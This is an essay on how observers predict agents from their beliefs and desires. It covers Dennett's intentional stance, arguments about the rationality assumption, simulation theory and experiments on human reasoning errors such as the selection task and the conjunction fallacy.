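# The rationality assumption in predicting limited and error-prone agents from their beliefs and goals

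## Predicting an agent from its beliefs and desires

People predict one another mostly by asking what the other person believes and wants, and then expecting that person to act sensibly on it. If a friend has promised to come to dinner at eight and knows that the trains are on strike, she will probably set out early or take the car. Predicting this requires no facts about her brain, but the predictor must assume that she will act in a way that fits her beliefs and desires. This is the rationality assumption. It is useful but awkward, because people forget things, miscalculate and fool themselves, and the animals and machines that people predict in the same way have defects of their own.

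The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, named this method the intentional stance and compared it with two other ways of predicting things.

### Three stances towards a chess computer

His example is a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

A player using the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the effects of the input through the circuits until the machine prints a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. People use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, where one obvious condition is enough to predict the outcome. For example, they can predict that a computer will not respond if they see that it is unplugged.

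A player who takes the design stance ignores the electronics and predicts the machine's moves from what its makers built it to do. Someone who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions by hand, provided that nothing breaks. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but knowing its design doesn't help predict what it will do when full of liquid helium. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) find two ways to define the design stance. One of them requires the predictor to take the intentional stance towards the object's designer, so the prediction still assumes rationality, but in the maker instead of the machine.

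In 1971 Dennett judged that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the computer's goals and information about the position, and to expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, and it assumes both that the computer works as designed and that the design is optimal. Even if both assumptions hold, the prediction can fail because the opponent may be wrong about the computer's information or goals, several moves may be equally good, or the opponent may be worse than the computer at finding the best one.

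As chess computers improved, it became harder to tell whether a surprising move was a mistake. Murray Campbell helped design Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he recalls many moves that upset the team. They would assume a bug, investigate at length, and find that every other move would have lost or badly weakened the position. He suggests that human players have mental "censors" that discard most moves as senseless but occasionally discard a good one. A surprising act is therefore weak evidence of irrationality when the agent may reason better than the observer.

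The stance can be informative even when it doesn't identify a single act. Dennett notes that in a typical chess position the rules allow very many moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

### Dennett's recipe

*True Believers* describes the procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the predictor predicts that the system will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

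Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have. For beliefs, the predictor ascribes every truth that is relevant to the agent's interests and available from its experience. If a man stood by, awake and sighted, while someone loaded a gun, it is hard to accept that he did not know it was loaded. Dennett concedes that this rule ascribes somewhat too many beliefs, since everyone forgets things, and that it misses false ones. A false belief needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool. For desires, the predictor starts from a basic list (survival, food, comfort, absence of pain, procreation, entertainment) and adds whatever the agent believes to be the best means to these.

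Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. The predictor ascribes to the mouse beliefs about the cat and the cheese, a desire to eat and a desire to avoid danger, and predicts that it will go right. Dennett points out that even this prediction relies on logic, because the mouse has to get from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" to the conclusion that it had better not go left. The predictor need not imagine the mouse reciting the argument, but the prediction no longer holds if the mouse cannot draw that conclusion. Dennett's policy is to start by assuming that an agent reasons perfectly and then revise downward.

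### The Sherlock Holmes case

In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) takes a richer case from detective fiction. Sherlock Holmes's opponent has hidden a photograph in a room. While she is next door, Holmes has his companion Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire". She runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place as Holmes watches.

In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Scandal in Bohemia*, the details differ a little. Holmes, disguised as an injured clergyman, is already lying on a couch in the sitting room of his opponent, Irene Adler. A smoke-rocket comes through the window, a hired crowd shouts "Fire!", and Adler half-draws the photograph from a recess behind a sliding panel. Holmes calls out that it is a false alarm, and she puts the photograph back.

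Few people would have devised the plan, Cherniak remarks, but anyone who hears the set-up can foresee what she will do. The forecast assumes rationality at six points:

1. Adler forms the belief that the evidence supports. Smoke and shouting make her think that the house is on fire.
2. She recalls the relevant things she already believes, and in time: the photograph is behind the panel, and fire destroys paper.
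3. She puts these together and concludes that the photograph may burn unless she moves it.
4. Her beliefs do not conflict on the point. If she also believed that the photograph was safe at her bank, Holmes could not tell which belief she would act on.
5. Her desires have a stable order, with the photograph above anything else she might save.
6. She picks an act that serves the strongest desire and carries it out, where she might have frozen or run into the street.

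She is still an imperfect reasoner. In her farewell letter she admits she had heard months earlier that if the King of Bohemia, who wanted the photograph back, employed anyone, it would certainly be Holmes. She knew enough to suspect a trick but worked it out only after the alarm. An agent who weighed everything she knew at once might have left the panel alone. The plan relied on her drawing the immediate conclusions from the alarm without suspecting a trick.

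Holmes's next prediction failed. He expected to find Irene Adler still in bed at eight the following morning, but by then she had realized that the clergyman was Holmes in disguise, followed him home to make sure, and left for the Continent with the photograph. Her reasoning was excellent, but Holmes was wrong about what she believed.

Cherniak's retelling leaves out Holmes's own explanation of the trick. Holmes says that a woman who thinks her house is on fire instinctively rushes to what she values most, and that he has exploited this impulse before. His reasoning is closer to a design-stance prediction, because it relies on a known regularity in how people behave when alarmed. Predicting from the woman's beliefs and desires gives the same result here, so the plan's success does not show which method a predictor needs.

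### Ideal rationality

A single assumption, that the agent reasons and chooses perfectly, would cover both the inferences and the choice. Ideal rationality in this sense has three parts.

Deductive closure is the condition that an agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes: if *B* is the set of its beliefs and *q* follows from *B*, then *q* is in *B* too. Consistency is the condition that *B* holds no contradiction, whether open (*p* and not-*p*) or tacit (*p*, "if *p* then *q*", and not-*q*). The third part concerns choice. The agent takes the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

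EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, P(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to each state, and U(*a*, *s*) is how good the result of the act would be for the agent in that state.

Suppose that the photograph has a utility of 100 for Adler, that the danger and trouble of fetching it have a utility of −5, and that she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will burn if she leaves it. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70 and fetching it 100 − 5 = 95, so she fetches it. Now suppose she also thinks there is an even chance that someone in the room will snatch the photograph once she takes it out. The expected utility of fetching it drops to 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, so she leaves it. Her desires are the same in both cases. An ideally rational agent chooses the best act given its own beliefs and desires, so it can still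 be badly mistaken about the world.

Closure is the most demanding of the three conditions. A single belief has infinitely many consequences, and Cherniak observes that most of them are too complex to state in a lifetime. He mentions Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, an ideally rational agent who accepts the axioms already believes it. Mathematicians who accepted the axioms had not settled the conjecture when Cherniak wrote. Choosing well requires less than closure, since an agent can ignore consequences that don't affect anything it wants, but the agent must still make every useful inference, however hard.

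### Five ways of falling short

Agents disappoint a predictor who expects ideal behaviour for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different repair.

Ignorance is the mildest limitation. Adler did not know that the clergyman was Holmes, and a perfect reasoner with the same information could have made the same mistake. The predictor corrects the list of beliefs and keeps the rationality assumption. Dennett observes that people try this kind of correction first, supposing that the person must not have heard or must not know English.

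Limited computation is a different problem from missing information. A chess player knows the rules and can see the position, which together determine the best move, but lacks the time and memory to work it out.

Dennett bets that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few slips of the tongue. Such slips are random, with no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out over many trials. His other exceptions have different causes. Mathematicians who mishear the question lack information, and uncooperative ones have other desires.

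Systematic bias recurs in the same direction, so it does not average out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list time-inconsistency among hundreds of human biases. For example, a person may resolve every evening to get up at six and then switch off the alarm every morning. A predictor who treats this as random error will be wrong in the same way every day.

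If an agent's errors follow a pattern, knowing that pattern can help predict what the agent will do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) presents Maia, a chess model built to match human moves at different skill levels. Maia matches them much more often than earlier engines, and the paper extends its methods to predicting human errors. However, Maia predicts moves without any account of what the player believes.

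When an agent malfunctions, the predictor has no reasoning to reconstruct. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of Deep Blue's designers has said that in the first game of the 1997 match a glitch kept the computer from selecting a move it had analysed, so it made a random one, which Kasparov took for deep strategy. TIME, in what seems to be the same story, says only that a glitch may have been responsible. If the account is right, Kasparov mistook a bug for a good move, the reverse of the mistake that Campbell's team kept making.

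A malfunction violates the assumption that the machine works as designed, while bias and limited computation violate the assumption that the design is optimal. Slips are harder to classify, because misspeaking once a day is normal but misspeaking in every sentence probably indicates a malfunction.

### From goals to acts, and from acts to goals

The mouse example predicts what an agent will do from what it believes and wants. Often an observer instead sees the agent's actions and must infer its goals. Dennett imagines a man standing under a tree. This indicates that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett avoids this circularity by again assuming rationality, which here means that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have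 in their circumstances.

Holmes used Adler's desire to predict that she would run to the photograph, then used where she ran to infer where she believed it was. He could make the second inference because he already knew what she wanted. Anyone else in the room who saw her run to the panel could have inferred only that something behind it mattered to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann use three terms to make the difference exact. A policy (*π*) is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. A reward function (*R*) assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. A planner (*p*) is the procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. All of the agent's skill and biases belong to the planner, and so do its false beliefs, since the scheme has no separate place for beliefs. A perfect planner turns any reward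 function into the policy that gets the most reward, while a "greedy" planner produces a policy that takes the most reward available at the next step.

In forward prediction, the observer starts with the agent's planner *p* and reward function *R* and computes its policy *π*. If the observer is wrong about the planner, a forecast eventually fails and reveals the error. In inverse inference, the observer starts with *π* and wants to find *R*, which requires an assumption about *p*. Suppose a chess player gives up her queen for nothing. If her planner is perfect, she wanted to lose the queen; if it is weak, she wanted to win and overlooked the reply. The observer sees the same move either way, so a wrong assumption about her planner can lead to a wrong goal without causing any prediction to fail.

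In both directions, the observer has to decide how rational to take the agent to be. Ideal rationality excludes much of what finite agents actually do, but with no rationality condition, any set of beliefs and desires is compatible with any act. The observer therefore needs a sense of "rational" that is weak enough to be true of real agents and still strong enough to exclude some behaviour.

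## Why prediction is said to need rationality, and whether likeness to ourselves would do

The idea that an interpreter has to assume rationality began as advice about translation. Dennett took it from his teacher W. V. Quine. Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who had also studied with Quine, developed their own versions.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated before. She notices that speakers agree to every sentence of the form "*q* ka bu *q*". If "ka" means "and" and "bu" means "not", they are agreeing, for example, that it is raining and not raining. Quine's advice is to reject that translation, because a translation error is more likely than a whole people accepting open contradictions.

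Davidson and Lewis extended this advice from words to minds. Under their principle of charity, an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that make the agent largely rational and right. Davidson relied on observable behaviour as evidence, especially the sentences a person asserts, while Lewis let the interpreter use any physical fact about the person.

### The argument from prediction

Dennett uses charity to explain how prediction is possible at all. His argument has four premises:

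1. Behaviour alone does not settle what an agent believes or wants. As with the man under the tree, several pairs of belief and desire fit the same act equally well.
2. If foolish acts are possible, every pair fits. The man might want to get wet, believe that he would get wet in the open, and stay under the tree anyway.
3. An ascription that fits every act predicts none. If the man can want to get wet, know how to, and not do it, then his beliefs and desires are no help in guessing what he will do next.
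4. People do predict each other successfully from beliefs and desires.

Dennett concludes that interpreters must assume the agent is rational in order to rule out foolish acts. In *Intentional Systems* he requires the strong assumption that the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Without it, he writes, the predictor cannot rule out that the agent will do something "utterly stupid", and so has gained no predictive power.

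The premises don't support a condition as strong as closure. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, imagine a creature that believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but goes on to believe *q* only 87 per cent of the time. Ascribing beliefs to it would still help predict what it does. They think prediction could at most require agents to draw the conclusions they consider relevant to their plans, and even that is too much to expect of real creatures. Premise 3 is a problem only for agents whose acts have no dependable connection with their beliefs and desires. An agent can be far from perfectly rational and still have that connection.

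### Revising downward

Dennett's policy of starting from perfect rationality and revising downward is less demanding in practice than it sounds, because the predictor only has to be sure that the agent can reach the conclusions that matter in its present situation. For Holmes's plan to work, Adler had to infer from the smoke that the photograph was in danger, but she didn't need to be able to follow a proof in arithmetic.

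In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett on what a revised standard would look like. Let *T* be the set of inferences that take an agent from its beliefs to further beliefs. For an ideally rational agent, *T* contains every valid inference, while for a real agent it contains fewer, though it cannot be empty or the agent would not count as having beliefs. The predictor must find the right *T* for the particular agent.

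However, Dennett was reluctant to fix a *T* for people in general, or for ten-year-old girls. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that makes a game legal as long as it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. The comparison is fair if *T* defines good reasoning, since allowing a mistake doesn't make it good reasoning. But the comparison matters less to a predictor, who wants to know which mistakes the agent will make and doesn't have to approve of them. Dennett's policy gives her a starting point and a direction, but it doesn't tell her which inferences to remove or when to stop. In *True Believers* he says that irrationality and limited powers of inference raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation" and sets them aside.

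### Whether the constraint has to be rationality

Interpreters need some way to rule out the interpretation that the man wants to get wet but stays under his tree. They may not need a special assumption of rationality to do this, because ordinary scientific standards might be enough.

Suppose Quine's linguist finds speakers agreeing to "*p* ka *q*" when they accept *p* and reject *q*. She could translate "ka" as "or" and take the speakers to be rational, or translate it as "and" and take them to be confused. The first translation lets her predict how they will respond to many other sentences, while the second lets her predict hardly anything, since there are endless ways of being confused. She should choose "or" because it lets her predict more, which is how scientists choose between theories of anything else.

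The same standard can favour interpreting people as irrational. Suppose the speakers use "ka" just as English speakers use "and", except that they reject any compound containing one difficult sentence. If the linguist supposes that this sentence overloads them, she can predict when they will go wrong. The better theory is then one on which the speakers are irrational. If interpretation works like this, interpreters discover from the evidence how rational people are, much as physicists discovered that electrons have negative charge.

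A result in decision theory supports the same point. Frank Ramsey showed how to work out the strength of a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences. If the preferences meet certain conditions, her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But Lyle Zynda has shown that any preferences that fit such beliefs also fit degrees of belief that break those laws. Both descriptions are orderly and narrow down what the person believes, so an interpreter needs some further reason to prefer the rational one.

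Another of Dennett's arguments is about what mental words mean, and it owes more to Gilbert Ryle, with whom he studied at Oxford. If someone intends to leave the room and nothing interferes, she heads for the door. If she opened her mouth or raised an arm instead, she would not have intended to leave, because heading for the door is part of what "intending to leave" means. On this view, rationality is built into the concepts of belief and intention, so a predictor cannot use them without assuming that the agent is rational.

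Fodor and Lepore reply by supposing that "belief" does by definition apply only to states that are mostly true and coherent. If people's states turn out not to be, then people have "shmeliefs", which are just like beliefs except that the definition doesn't guarantee their truth. A predictor could use shmeliefs just as well. The argument from meaning may be correct about the English word "belief", but it can't show that agents are rational or that a predictor has to think so.

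Dennett also appeals to evolution, suggesting that forming beliefs would not help a creature survive unless the beliefs were generally true. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats all similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs and may live longer because of them. Fodor and Lepore add that even if the evolutionary argument succeeded, it would make the truth of our beliefs a fact about our evolutionary history. It could give a predictor evidence that people are mostly right, but it could not show that interpretation requires assuming they are.

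### Predicting from regularities

Fodor and Lepore think that dependable regularities are enough to connect beliefs and desires to behaviour, without an assumption of rationality. Some chess players always fall for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Their opponents can predict that they will overlook the fork without knowing what is wrong with how they plan. Similarly, anyone can predict that other people will see the Moon as larger when it is near the horizon. A customer expecting tomorrow's newspaper relies on the newsboy's intention to deliver it, and on the fact that people generally do what they intend. She has never asked why delivering it is his best option. Fodor and Lepore don't deny that his reasoning is probably rational, but they think rationality usually becomes relevant later, when someone wonders why he is so reliable.

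The Moon example is weaker than the other two because it concerns how things look and involves no choice. The chess example is better, but the player who falls for the fork presumably also wants to win, sees most threats and moves his pieces for reasons. Fodor and Lepore anticipate the objection that such predictions work only against a background of rationality and reply that nobody has shown this.

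Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, makes the alternative more precise with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Suppose an observer thinks that the robot wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. To predict anything, the observer needs a rule that connects these states to movement. It could be Dennett's rule that the robot does whatever is most rational given its beliefs and desires, or it could be a simple regularity, that the robot turns towards room X if it wants to recharge and believes that the station is in room X. The observer can use the second rule without judging whether turning that way is rational.

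The regularity could even be a fallacy. Datteri considers a system that comes to believe *a* whenever it believes *b* and "if *a* then *b*". From "the floor is wet" and "if it has rained, the floor is wet", it would always conclude that it has rained. An observer who knew this could predict its beliefs. Datteri suggests calling this approach a "mentalistic design stance", because the observer ascribes beliefs and desires to the system but treats the links between them as mechanical.

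These examples refute the claim that prediction from beliefs and desires always needs an assumption of rationality, but they also show why the assumption is useful. Someone has to learn each regularity, usually by watching the agent, and it covers only the situations it describes. If the newsboy's usual road floods, we can't tell from "he delivers the paper" which way he will go. A predictor who knows that he wants to deliver it and which other roads he has heard of can work out an answer by assuming he is rational, without having seen him in a flood.

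### Measuring others against ourselves

A predictor facing the flood could also ask what she would do in the newsboy's place. Richard Grandy called the rule behind this approach the principle of humanity. Under it, an interpreter should ascribe the beliefs, desires and errors that she would have in the agent's place. Dennett calls such rules projective, in contrast to normative rules such as charity, under which she should ascribe the beliefs and desires the agent ought to have.

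Stich defends a projective view. He argues that to say someone believes it is raining is to say she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely "it is raining". Part of this similarity is that the two states lead to similar inferences. An interpreter therefore compares people with herself rather than with a standard of ideal rationality. Stich uses an example of two factory workers to show the difference between these comparisons.

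Oscar is an engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. One day there is an explosion, and three years later a board of inquiry asks why he didn't prevent it. An expert testifies that Oscar's data logically entailed an equation that every competent safety engineer knows is a sign of trouble. But deriving the equation from the data requires a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident, so nobody could have expected Oscar to see the connection.

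Otto has a simpler job. He has to memorize a list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. The board would blame him but understand his failure if he had been asleep, had never learned the list or had some sinister motive. It would not accept that he knew the list, was paying attention and saw the light, but that ordering the evacuation never occurred to him.

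Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs. An ideally rational agent would have reached both conclusions, so deductive closure gives no basis for distinguishing the two failures. Yet people treat them very differently, which Stich explains by saying that everyone can imagine making Oscar's mistake but nobody can imagine making Otto's. When people can't imagine making a mistake, they look for a hidden belief or motive behind it, and if they find none, they begin to doubt that ordinary talk of belief applies.

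The contrast is good evidence against closure as an account of how people judge one another, but weaker evidence for likeness. Otto needed one easy step, while Oscar needed a theorem that nobody had proved, so a rule that graded inferences by difficulty would lead to the same judgments without comparing the agent to the interpreter. The two explanations are hard to separate among people, because what is difficult for one person is usually difficult for others.

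Charity and humanity may also serve different purposes. Quine wrote that ordinary people report what others think by projecting themselves into the speaker's state of mind, and he gave charity as a rule for linguists writing a translation manual. Someone predicting a colleague in conversation has little time and plenty of experience of being human, while someone developing a theory of human reasoning can take years and has no reason to use herself as the standard.

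### Simulation

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman turned projection into a theory of how people predict one another. As Nichols, Stich and colleagues describe it in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, each person has a system that turns her beliefs and desires into decisions. To predict someone else, she takes this system "off-line", so that its decisions no longer control her actions, and supplies it with the other person's beliefs and desires in place of her own. She then predicts that the other person will make the decision the system reaches. The rival view, the theory-theory, is that people predict one another from a store of information about how people behave, much of it unconscious.

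If simulation works, it solves the problem of revising downward. The predictor doesn't have to decide which inferences an agent will miss, because her own decision system will tend to miss the same ones. Gordon mentions chess players who report picturing the board from the other side, taking the opponent's pieces as their own, and deciding what to do. A player who does this will overlook roughly what an opponent of the same strength overlooks.

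However, introspection is poor evidence for the theory. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, point out that people asked how many windows their house has usually imagine walking through it and counting. They are still using stored knowledge of the house. Imagining oneself in another person's place may also draw on stored knowledge about people.

Dennett's objection is that nobody can simulate a suspension bridge without a theory of bridges, and he suggests that the same is true of simulating a person. Someone can pretend to be a bridge in a high wind, but what she imagines happening will depend on what she knows about engineering.

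The obvious reply is that a person can experiment on her own mind to predict someone else's behaviour, whereas she has no bridge inside her to experiment on. Nichols and colleagues make the same distinction, although they reject simulation as an account of how people predict behaviour. A computer model that predicts when a forest fire will reach a town needs information about wind, moisture and trees. Off-line simulation needs no such information, because it uses a mechanism that already works in the same way as the thing it predicts. Dennett's objection is therefore strongest where the predictor and the agent work differently.

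### Langer's lottery tickets

The two theories differ on when people's predictions will be wrong. If people simulate, they should correctly predict even a strange choice, as long as they would make it themselves in the same situation. If they rely on stored information, they should mispredict the choice whenever that information omits the effect behind it.

The psychologist Ellen Langer had found a suitable effect in 1975. A few days before the Super Bowl, she sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers chose their ticket and others took the only one she offered. The day before the game, she asked each buyer how much they would sell the ticket back for. Buyers who had been given no choice asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67, although choosing a ticket does not improve its chances of winning.

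Stich and Nichols described this experiment to a group of undergraduates and asked them to predict the result. The students expected no significant difference. Paul Harris and Goldman objected that the test was unfair. Langer's buyers had each experienced only one condition and had held their tickets for days. The students heard about both conditions within a couple of minutes, so they might have simulated the wrong beliefs and desires. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism.

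Nichols and colleagues then ran a better test in two stages. In the first, 30 people came to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical. As a reward, the experimenter entered them in a lottery with a $30 prize, giving half of them a ticket and letting the other half pick one of three. After judging sentences for about five minutes, they named a price at which they would sell their ticket. In the second stage, 77 other people watched a videotape of this procedure, either with or without the choice of tickets, and predicted the answers and selling price of the person on the tape.

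| | No choice of ticket | Choice of ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers, average asking price | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| Ticket holders in the later study | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Observers' predictions | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Observers' predictions, leaving out those above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the two groups of observers was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues conclude that the observers were not simulating. The observers came from the same population as the ticket holders, so their decision systems should have worked the same way, and they had watched everything that happened.

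The evidence is suggestive but not as strong as that. With the extreme answers removed, the observers' predictions differ in the right direction, but only by $1.15, compared with a real difference of $4.69. With fewer than 40 observers in each group and such scattered answers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In addition, the person on the tape was a confederate of the experimenters, so the observers had no real decision to predict.

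The original effect may not be robust, either. Anton Kühberger and three colleagues tried to reproduce it and failed. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) reply that their argument doesn't need the effect to be easy to produce. They argue that their own ticket holders showed it, whatever the cause, and that observers who could see the whole situation should have been able to simulate it.

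They also cite an experiment in which people mispredicted themselves. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed students a mug and asked some of them to imagine owning it and predict how much money they would want in exchange for it. Everyone then received a real mug and the chance to exchange it. In one group, students who had predicted an average of $3.73 asked for $5.40, and students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. The predictor and the agent were the same person a few minutes apart, so a difference between minds cannot explain the error. Either people don't simulate such choices, or imagining that one owns a mug is a poor substitute for owning it. Either way, being just like the agent was not enough for a correct prediction.

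The observers of the videotape did much better on the grammar questions, predicting 84 per cent of the answers correctly, with the experimenters' own judgements as the standard. Nichols and colleagues think it plausible that people do this by simulation, in which the predictor reads the sentence, notices whether it sounds right to her, and assumes it will sound the same to others. She has the actual sentence in front of her, so she doesn't have to pretend anything. In a later paper, *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols give up asking whether "simulation" is right or wrong, because the word covers too many processes. They accept that people simulate by reacting to the actual situation, but remain doubtful about simulation that starts from pretended beliefs and desires.

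A defender can also propose that simulation works only for intelligible steps, such as getting from "all Italians like pasta" and "Maria is Italian" to "Maria likes pasta". Asking an extra five dollars for a ticket because one picked it is not such a step. With this restriction, Langer's ticket result no longer counts against the theory, but simulation also no longer explains how people predict one another's irrational choices, which was much of its advantage over charity.

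### What likeness offers for agents unlike us

Stich accepts that his view has a limit. If we interpret others by comparing them with ourselves, agents whose inferences differ too much from ours have no beliefs we can comfortably describe. He says this is why we can't explain the exotic and the insane in ordinary psychological terms.

Fodor and Lepore object that what an agent can believe shouldn't depend on what its interpreter can say. They give the example of a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, a technical topic in philosophy. The child may reasonably suspect that his father has beliefs about it that the child can't understand. On a strictly projective view, this suspicion contradicts itself, since no state of the child's own would lead him to say such things.

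Charity has no such limit. Dennett applies the intentional stance to birds, fish, spiders and even clams. He predicts, for example, that a clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. The predictor works out what a creature with a clam's needs and information ought to do, without having to know what it is like to be a clam. But Dennett finds that the method also works on lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to ground and can be "tricked" into taking a second-best path. Because the rule applies so widely, a predictor can't learn much from it about how any particular agent reasons.

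Likeness can still help us predict an unfamiliar agent if we share a task with it. A chess player can look at the board from a computer's side and see many of its good moves. But she is using a human decision system, which may discard moves the computer would consider. Murray Campbell suspected this of human players when Deep Blue's moves surprised his team. To correct for the difference, she needs to know how the computer works, and she is then predicting from a theory, as we would expect from Dennett's objection.

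It isn't clear which assumption people make about robots. Datteri observes that studies of the intentional stance in human–robot interaction mostly test whether people ascribe mental states. In the InStance questionnaire, one of the most developed of these tests, participants see photographs of 34 scenarios involving a robot called iCub and choose between two descriptions of each. Someone who prefers the description in terms of beliefs and desires might expect iCub to act rationally, make human mistakes or follow fixed rules, and her choice doesn't show which.

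The difference matters most when an agent fails in a way that no human would. The board suspected Otto of inattention or a sinister motive because of what it knew about human beings, who don't simply fail to connect an instruction they know with a signal they see. If a control program registers the red light and has the evacuation rule in memory but issues no order, an engineer who reasons as the board did will look for a hidden goal when she should look for a bug.

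## Whether the assumption is false of human beings

Human beings make mistakes that an ideal reasoner would not, and psychologists have recorded many of them. Their results suggest an argument against the intentional stance:

1. Anyone who predicts people from the intentional stance assumes that they are rational.
2. People reason badly, and many of their errors are systematic biases.
3. So the assumption is false of people. If only rational agents can have beliefs, people don't have beliefs either.

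Hardly anyone wants to accept that people have no beliefs. Dennett's early view offers a way to resist the argument. Stich (1985) spells out this reply in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* before rejecting it. On Dennett's view, an agent that infers irrationally is not an intentional system, so it has no beliefs. But to infer is to form new beliefs from old ones, so an agent without beliefs doesn't infer at all. If this is right, no experiment could show that people infer irrationally, and psychologists who think they have shown it must have misread their data.

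### The selection task

Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. A participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. She is told a rule, that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and must say which cards she needs to turn over to find out whether it is true. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a card that pairs a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the even number doesn't help, because the rule holds for that card whatever letter is on the other side.

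Stich reports that in one group of 128 university students, only five answered correctly. The wrong answers follow a pattern. According to *Psychology Classics* (2012), about 45 per cent of people typically choose the vowel and the even number, about 35 per cent choose the vowel alone, and about 4 per cent choose the right pair. Someone who assumed perfect logic would therefore predict about one answer in 25 correctly, while someone who had learned the usual mistake would predict almost half correctly.

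People do much better when the rule is about something familiar. Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird also ran the task with envelopes and the rule that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. The logic is the same, but in one such experiment 22 out of 24 people got it right.

The poor results with abstract rules persist through large changes to the task's design and wording, as Stich notes. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) still give the task's great difficulty as one reason for the enormous amount of research on it. Researchers now disagree mainly about how to interpret people's answers.

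### The Linda problem

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of Linda, who is 31, single, clever and outspoken. As a philosophy student she worried about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many chose the feminist bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so P(A and B) can never be higher than P(A).

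Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge probability by resemblance, and that they average the resemblances when a description has two parts. Suppose someone thinks a man has a 10 per cent chance of being a lawyer and an 80 per cent chance of being a Republican. By averaging, she would give him a 45 per cent chance of being a Republican lawyer, but the correct figure cannot be above 10 per cent.

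Perhaps people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman gave the two descriptions to different people, so that nobody could compare them. According to Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, 86 people each ranked five statements by probability, with 1 as the most probable. The average rank was 3.3 for "bank teller and feminist" and 4.4 for "bank teller".

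Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later version with 1,032 people online. They showed each participant only one of four descriptions and asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fit it. They also asked about James, a rebellious dropout who came from a bohemian family and went to Asia to learn crafts.

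| Average estimate out of 100 | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely description (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely description (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, people asked about feminist bank tellers gave a number almost twice as high as people asked about bank tellers. There was no such effect with James. The fallacy is real, but it doesn't appear with every character who seems suited to it. The experiment shows that people's way of estimating doesn't follow the conjunction rule, but it can't show that any individual held two conflicting beliefs, because each participant gave only one of these estimates for Linda.

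How often people make errors also depends on their circumstances. Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that significantly fewer people committed the fallacy when they could earn a little money for a correct answer. The number fell dramatically when people could consult others, especially in groups of three. A predictor should therefore expect the fallacy less often from a committee than from a student answering a questionnaire alone.

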